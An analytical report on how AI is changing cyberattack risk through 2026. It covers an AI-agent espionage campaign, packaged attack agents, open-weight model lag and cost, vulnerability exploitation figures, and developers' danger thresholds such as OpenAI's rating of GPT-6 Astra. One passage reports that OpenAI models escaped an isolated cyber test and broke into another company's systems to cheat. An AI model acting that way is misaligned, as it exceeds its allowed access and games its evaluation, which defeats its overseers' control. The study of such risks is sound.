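Some of these errors are easy to catch. A bad password fails on the first try, although the failed login may also alert the defenders. It takes more knowledge to recognise that a supposedly secret document is public or that a stolen database is worthless. The professional group had people who could do this, while a novice might have believed the AI. The group's expertise therefore made up for some of the AI's unreliability.

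If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into between 10% and 20% of its targets. A skilled, well-funded attacker did real harm even though its agent made frequent errors and it failed to get into most of its targets. We would expect this if misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears. But the success rate is very uncertain, because Anthropic may have missed some intrusions and may have banned the accounts before the group had finished with every target.

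The campaign doesn't fit neatly into Irregular's division of attackers into those who lose little when an attack fails and those, often working for states, who lose a lot. This group worked for a state, but it targeted about 30 organisations at once and apparently accepted that most attempts would fail. How much an attacker loses from a failure seems to depend more on the particular operation than on whether the attacker is a criminal or a spy.

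We also don't know how much the AI added, because a state group might have broken into a handful of 30 organisations without it. The clearest gain is in labour. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work they would otherwise have done themselves, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but this is a forecast, since its evidence concerns a well-resourced professional group. Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which names no victims.

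The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, but it wrote its own software to connect them to the AI, divide the work among several agents and track progress. In 2025, an attacker who wanted such software had to be able to build it.

### The rise in attacks from September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 attackers could get similar software ready-made. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software packages in which AI agents carry out the attack. Like Metasploit, these packages were originally developed for authorised security testing. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these packages, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the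 European Commission in October.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to exploit many weaknesses in an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could use for further work.

The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of the packages, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run on a large scale.

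The timing supports the view that misuse becomes dangerous when a capability becomes reliable and easy to use. About a year passed between the espionage campaign and the marked rise in attacks. Criminals had a motive throughout that year, so if a first success were enough, the rise should have come sooner. According to the NCSC, a cheaper and simpler way to exploit old weaknesses spread in 2026.

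The NCSC had also predicted something like this. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own. IT Pro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the same forecast as saying that intrusions would increase through improvements to existing methods, with no new kinds of attack. An explanation that predicted the pattern deserves more weight than one fitted to it afterwards, although this was a fairly safe prediction.

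*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) reported that three barriers to criminals' use of AI were starting to fall: restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics. Allodi and colleagues' model of work-averse attackers would predict the last barrier. Axios also found underground markets selling modified models and AI-powered hacking services, much as earlier sellers had rented out exploit kits.

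The strongest objection to crediting ease of use is that the models also became much more capable during the same year. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. A package is useless unless its model can do the work, so the same packages might have achieved very little with the open models of 2025. The NCSC's explanation also includes "capable" models as well as cheap ones.

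However, the open models that attackers could download by September 2026 were still well short of the best. One of the strongest, GLM-5.2, had stalled partway through The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. In a joint UK–US test described by NIST, the US standards institute, another open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced the most serious kind of working exploit in none of 41 attempts. The most capable models did so in about 20 of 41. The rise therefore seems to have begun before open models could reliably complete a whole break-in.

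That would make sense if the attackers tried many organisations and needed only one forgotten password or unprotected system at each victim. On this reading, the packages had become easy to use while the models inside them were still unreliable at long attacks, but attackers lost so little when an attempt failed that they could keep trying. The main uncertainty is how many attackers used resold access to commercial models, some of which were much more dependable.

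Better detection could also explain part of the rise. These attacks are noisy, which makes them easy to spot. Once investigators learn to recognise a package, they can identify attacks they might previously have recorded as ordinary scanning. The FBI's warning and the news from the European Commission probably led more victims to look for such attacks. Some criminals may also have swapped older tools for AI agents, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total.

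The timing of future rises could help distinguish these explanations. If packaging matters most, attacks should increase soon after a new package appears, whichever models people run in it. If the models matter most, attacks with an existing package should increase when a better model comes out. Public figures don't seem detailed enough to test this. A "marked rise" is also imprecise, so for now the NCSC's findings are moderate evidence for the ease-of-use answer.

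The noise fits the cost-of-failure answer. The NCSC believes standard security practices would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which implies that most victims were organisations with weak basic protection. An attacker with such noisy tools would do best against unmonitored networks, as Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra also suggested. The NCSC warns that later packages may be stealthier.

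### How quickly capability reaches attackers

Developers run closed models on their own computers, so they can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. They lose those options once they publish a model's weights. The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use the same abilities without supervision.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay in July 2026 by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of an earlier closed model that had similar results. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, where an agent has to keep a long attack going, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result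 weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best open model can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the best closed model can. The lag is also shorter than the time models take to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length, which AISI's trend implies is about 11 months. On those averages, open models would reach 50% success before closed models reach 80%, so a company that waits for 80% before restricting its own model would be acting when attackers can already download a less reliable one.

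AISI also compared costs. The last column of the table covers only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per task both models always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

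The last column is the fairer comparison because it covers only tasks that both models always solved. On these tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. But they are presumably among the easier tasks, so the column doesn't show what a difficult attack would cost. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running a downloaded model would pay for computing instead.

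Such large price differences can make up for a low success rate. An attacker with $1,000 could buy about 12 full-length runs with Opus 4.5 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker would need a success rate of 22% per run with Opus 4.5 but only 0.36% with DeepSeek V4-Pro, assuming the runs are independent. But the extra runs help only if the cheaper model can sometimes succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best, so hundreds of runs might all have failed at the same step.

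By December the best open model could do considerably more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with a closed model Anthropic released in June. Both models attacked three simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

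| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with baseline protection, starting inside | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| Harder version, starting outside | 1 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

With so few runs, the small differences between the models mean little. Twelve failures on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. The results do show that anyone can now download a model that sometimes takes over a modestly protected network by itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far less reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra, which always succeeded on Zero Energy.

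Kimi's successful runs cost about $42 each. If failed runs cost the same, each success costs about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second, counting the failures. A failed run could easily cost more if the agent continues until it reaches its token limit. Either sum is trivial compared with a ransom, so the model's low success rate wouldn't protect a company whose network nobody monitors. No defenders were responding to alerts on these networks. If they had been, Kimi's nine failures in ten on the second network would matter much more.

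Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot published the weights a little later, in November, so the downloadable model could not have caused the rise in attacks that began in September, although it may well add to that rise. AISI thinks open models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

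Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model AISI tested still matched Mythos 5, but AISI used the version that Moonshot offers through its own service and didn't test exploit writing, where the previous Kimi model had been weakest. An essay on Schneier on Security argues that limits on closed models alone "could buy us a few months at best", which is about what AISI measured.

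### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Beyond the single case of the espionage campaign, Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The company gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm.

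Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled users applying AI to live operations as well as to preparation. We would expect this if AI were making difficult work easier for less skilled users, but a risk score measures what an attacker tried to do and might have achieved, not how many people the 832 users harmed.

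Users' skill was a weak predictor of risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, they found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest. Davison (2026) reports in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* that the least skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20. Before AI, using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-trained group.

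The study's method could easily have produced a weak correlation, though. Claude judged each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and any errors in those judgements would weaken the correlation. The choice of accounts could weaken it too. If Anthropic notices some users because they are skilled and others because their requests are alarming, skill and risk will look less closely related among banned users than among attackers in general. The finding is consistent with the idea that AI narrows differences in skill, as RAND's trial with novices tentatively suggested, but it isn't independent proof.

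About 67% of the 832 attackers used AI to write malicious software, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The cost-of-failure answer predicts this pattern. Someone writing a program can test it in private and ask the AI to try again, whereas a mistake inside a live network may reveal the intruder. Attackers therefore had good reason to use an unreliable assistant for preparation first.

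Another, simpler explanation is that most people who use Claude Code want it to write software, and 80% of the banned users had misused that product. Attackers may also have needed less help once inside a network, or may have failed before they got that far. Over the year, their use of the models shifted towards later stages of an attack. Searches for valid accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9%, while phishing, a common way of getting in, fell by 8.6%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if attackers were coming to trust the models with riskier work.

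The group behind the espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and some low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to the software it built to let the AI carry an attack from one stage to the next. Once anyone can get such software in a ready-made package, having it will no longer distinguish skilled attackers from the rest.

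Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other suppliers to avoid being watched. The study also ends in March 2026, six months before the rise the NCSC reported.

### More recorded flaws and more exploited ones

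AI has increased the number of software flaws that people find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes AI-assisted searches caused most of the increase. It also reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400. Defenders have to deal with that larger number even though the percentage hasn't changed.

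But the share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. VulnCheck (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of the flaws recorded that year. An increase from 884 to 1,400 would be nearly 60%, which is smaller than the rise in recorded flaws but still large, and 2026 wasn't over.

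Even that may be too high. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to exploit new flaws at about two and a half times that monthly rate. At the earlier rate, the total would be around 860 and the share about 0.9%. With so many more flaws on record in 2026, a share that stayed near 1.4% after June would be worse than a falling one, because it would mean many more exploited flaws.

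VulnCheck's percentage is also easy to misread. It divides the number of flaws first seen exploited in a period by the number recorded in that period, and the two groups only partly overlap because many newly exploited flaws are months or years old. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws recorded that year.

Other organisations count differently, but they agree that exploitation is rising.

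| Organisation | Comparison | Recorded flaws | Newly exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 with all of 2025 | Monthly total doubled from January to August | 141, up from 127 |

*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Cisco Talos figures that use the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. They imply that the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by about a third. Based on the figures in *Google* (Greig, 2026), Google would count about 210 exploited flaws in 2026 if the pace of the first eight months continued, 67% more than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase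 as almost 100%, presumably because it compares different periods.

Exploitation has so far grown more slowly than discovery in the VulnCheck and Talos figures, which is some evidence against the view that a new capability causes harm as soon as it appears. AI models became very good at finding flaws in 2026, but attackers exploited very few of those flaws. Microsoft's October update came with 1,415 security advisories, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws. Garrity checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

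That comparison is weak evidence about attackers' own use of AI, because defenders found most of the recorded flaws in order to fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it. Attackers may also still exploit many of the flaws recorded this autumn, because exploitation takes time. For the flaws that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But Garrity found no surge in exploitation soon after publication. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025.

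Google's researchers think attackers are using AI mainly on flaws that are already public. They attribute the increase to the rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws rather than a flood of previously unknown ones, and suggest that AI may make it easier to study a patch and work out how to attack computers that lack it. However, VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws recorded in 2025 and found that much of the AI-generated code among them was broken or fake.

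The exploitation figures can also leave out the kind of attack the NCSC described. VulnCheck adds a flaw to its count when it first sees evidence that somebody has exploited it. If AI agents then attack a thousand more organisations through the same flaw, the count doesn't change. A forgotten password or an unprotected system may never appear in a list of software flaws. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise, officials said they had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers are using AI mostly to exploit old weaknesses in more places. The number of victims would be a better test of this explanation than the number of exploited flaws.

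## Where AI developers set their danger thresholds

Counts of victims and exploited flaws arrive months after attackers gain a new ability, so AI developers can't wait for them before deciding how to release a model. They test the model and compare the results with danger thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan to add safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish their thresholds in a safety framework. The wording of a threshold shows whether the company plans to act when a model first does something dangerous or when it can reliably help people do it.

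### What the biological and cyber thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches by giving "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to attacks.

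A model meets the Critical threshold for cyber if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The threshold doesn't mention the user's skill because the model does the work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing kinds of weapons. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use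 the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic compares this help with what the best AI models of 2023 could provide. The policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic still restricts its models' cyber abilities.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds on "additional expected harm at severe scale". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the harm must come from helping actors with low to medium resources. The cyber threshold does not specify a type of actor. In both cases, Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

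| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | People with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody specified | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
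| Google, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Google, cyber | Nobody specified | No generative AI |

None of these thresholds includes a success rate. Google's comes closest because it is based on expected harm, which depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. A thousand attackers who each have a 1% chance of success would produce ten successes on average, as would 20 attackers who each have a 50% chance. In principle, either group could push a model over Google's threshold. Google has to estimate the number of attackers and their success rate, and acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

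The thresholds for less skilled users also depend indirectly on reliability. A model that is usually wrong can't help them much, because they often can't tell which answers to trust, as the biology trials found. Anthropic's specialist team could make better use of an unreliable model. In its policy's change log, Anthropic explains that an earlier version of its lower weapons threshold was about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That is the argument for worrying more about novices than about experts.

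Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chances of success by 15% over the model before it, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would double those chances. However, a new model can cross a fixed threshold without adding anything to what people can already download. Google accounts for this later, when it decides whether to release a model, by considering what other public models can do. Anthropic also permits the argument that other models already offer the same capability, but its board must approve any risk report that relies heavily on it.

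### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has applied its highest cyber threshold, Critical, once. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

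According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July that models other than Astra had escaped from an isolated cyber test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. Because of the incident, it wanted protection against Astra's own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users.

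On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. The table compares the model's main success rates, taken from that document and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, with those of the company's previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same for flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
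| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| The same, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The second row is more informative than the first, because Astra may have seen material about the older flaws during training. OpenAI built the second test from 20 recent flaws to reduce this problem. Astra scored 39% on it, which would be 7.8 flaws, so the score must average several runs or include partial credit. The model was far from dependable on recent flaws, despite its perfect score on the older ones.

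The last two rows show how reliability compares with what the model can do with retries. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, four attempts would have raised its success rate from 55.9% to about 96%. It rose only to 68.7%, which means that many of its failures came on tasks it could rarely or never do. Astra's failures were mostly occasional, and a user could overcome nearly all of them by retrying.

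However, these rates cover known flaws and the analysis of existing programs, whereas the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems. For unknown flaws, OpenAI cited specific successes. Astra used two during the test on recent flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts these results took, so they show only that the model succeeded at least once.

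The Critical rating therefore seems to be based largely on peak capability, with the success rates as supporting evidence. OpenAI also had to judge whether its evidence was broad enough, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and it described only a few. Irregular found that Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings could be correct, since "hardened" covers products with very different levels of protection, but another company might have waited, given the same evidence. AISI didn't publish Astra's perfect record on its hardest simulated network until three months later.

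The rating delayed and restricted Astra's release but did not stop it. OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, but OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

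OpenAI then offered Astra to all its paying ChatGPT users over several days. The ordinary version can review code for security problems and repair them, but it refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the company in 2025 for not having worked out how to respond to a Critical model and for requiring too little certainty about its safeguards. OpenAI later designed much of that response while Astra was already in training.

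### Why set a threshold early

The Astra case gives some idea of how long safeguards take to build. OpenAI had 25 days between its first warning and its rating. On November 30, Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company that began this work only after a model became reliable would have to hold back a finished product or release it without enough protection. AISI's results on its hardest network also suggest that there may be no intermediate model to serve as a warning.

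Google sets "alert thresholds" below its danger thresholds, which should give it warning that a model may become dangerous before its next full assessment. In April it added a lower level for weapons risks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google also applies safeguards before models reach its main thresholds, according to a post it has since updated (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's August announcement served a similar purpose, because the company acted on a possibility it had not yet confirmed.

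Tests can also understate what a model will do for a determined attacker. Google notes that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in its own tests, and concludes that those tests should be conservative. Nobody knows how large the safety margin should be. An early version of Anthropic's policy used a sixfold buffer between current models and its thresholds. Anthropic dropped that rule in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

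A late decision does more harm if a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded or add protection to them. Google warns that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Even so, its framework allows the company to publish a dangerous model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. For open-weight models, there is a good case for acting on the first credible success instead of waiting until success becomes routine.

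### What an early alarm costs

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A security team that suspects a flaw often has to show that it is exploitable before anyone will fix it, and the ordinary version of Astra won't help with that step. OpenAI expected its safeguards to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security.

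Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes similar drawbacks. The company's generally available models block most cyber work, and it is still trying to reduce how many harmless coding requests they refuse. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. This helps organisations with the time and credentials to apply, but a volunteer who maintains a small free software project may not bother.

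Because attackers are rare, even an accurate safeguard can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose ten users in 100,000 want to break into somebody's network, and a safeguard blocks 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will stop nine or ten attackers and about 1,000 legitimate users. Blocking that many legitimate users may be reasonable if it prevents a catastrophe, but it is harder to justify if the model gives attackers little extra help.

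A warning can also lose credibility if nothing visible follows it. Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model crossed its threshold. The Active Site trial, whose participants could use that model, then found no clear benefit to novices. The trial couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' chances of success, and later models have fixed important errors that it exposed, so the result doesn't establish that the warning was a false alarm. A quiet period after a warning may also mean that the safeguards worked, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they did.

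The benefits and drawbacks of an early threshold depend on what it triggers. A company can start work on safeguards after one worrying success with almost no effect on users. Refusing whole categories of requests burdens users heavily, so the company should have better evidence of added danger before it does that. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra, introducing internal controls in August and restrictions on users at launch.

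### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a different reason to pay attention to first successes. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that once a leading company reaches a given level of AI ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and that permanently stopping its spread would require very intrusive controls. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments and companies should use it to make society harder to harm.

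On this view, a first success is the signal to start preparing, even if most of the harm would come after many people had the capability. The argument is weaker for a harm that one well-funded group could cause alone, because such a group may not need to wait for the capability to spread.

AI companies have adopted part of this approach by giving defenders their strongest models first. Google did so in October, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had earlier given its Mythos model to organisations that protect critical software. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

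Organisations have many flaws to repair and little time before an open-weight model could have abilities like Astra's. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, one could reach that level between about January and April 2027. At the repair rates Cyentia measured in 2021, organisations would fix at least 98% of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft software within four to seven months, but only 9% to 15% of those in their Linux and SAP software. Finding more flaws during those months doesn't help much with software that nobody updates, and could give attackers more flaws to exploit once they become public.

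In biology, the equivalent preparation includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving vaccines. CSIS notes that an update to the US government's screening framework was due in August 2025 and remains unfinished. By the time the guide came out in 2026, governments had failed to use part of whatever buffer the early models provided.

### Measuring the change in risk

Under several proposals, developers would measure how much a model changes an attacker's chances of success, as well as what the model can do in a test. CSIS considers a capability significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause a particular harm or substantially increases how quickly, widely, reliably or covertly they can cause it. A tester would first specify the harm and the actor, then identify the obstacle that AI removes. The tester should also record how much expertise the actor still needs, what physical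 obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

CSIS relates this to NIST's guidelines on managing AI misuse, which focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools an actor already has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and look for bottlenecks that AI could remove.

How much a company finds that AI increases people's ability can depend on whether it measures planning or finished laboratory work. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The Active Site trial found that AI had no significant effect on finishing the laboratory work.

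OpenAI's published evidence on Astra covers only part of the CSIS list. The company reported success rates and found that Astra needed far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests lower costs. But it compared Astra mainly with its own previous model, although attackers can also use downloadable models and ordinary hacking tools. It also didn't report what people of a stated skill level achieved with and without Astra.

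A threshold that specified a person, a task and a success rate would be clearer, but in biology it would be expensive to test. About 6.6% of the Active Site novices without AI finished the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as each group had in the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would cost around $8 million at the original cost per person, and developers would probably have replaced the models before it ended. Cyber tests are much cheaper to repeat, so it is harder to justify leaving a success rate out of cyber thresholds.

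Thresholds that include a number can also be disputed. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. In November the company said it might be about to meet that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted an outside investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company had already met it.

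In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that testers should also estimate whether attackers will adopt a capability and how much harm would follow. They use phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages, as a cautionary example. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sharp fall in attacks that year, which it linked to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails probably had not been limiting the criminals.

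Lukošiūtė and Swanda also gave three leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them but were right only 33% to 55% of the time. The researchers rated the risk as moderate, mainly because the help sped up familiar methods and a user still needed technical knowledge. Those scores are out of date, but the reasoning would still apply to a more accurate chatbot that left the user to do the difficult work.

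They propose comparing AI with attackers' existing tools, calculating costs and tracking how easy a capability is to obtain and use. They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. They accept that their list of factors is incomplete but argue that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to study.

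Their advice to track ease of use has held up well. In early 2025 they noted that AI agents often needed custom software that took great skill to build, and they expected more attackers to use agents if that obstacle disappeared. The group behind that year's espionage campaign built its own software. In November 2026 the NCSC largely attributed the low cost of the new attacks to ready-made software packages. A company tracking only its own models' test scores would have missed that change.
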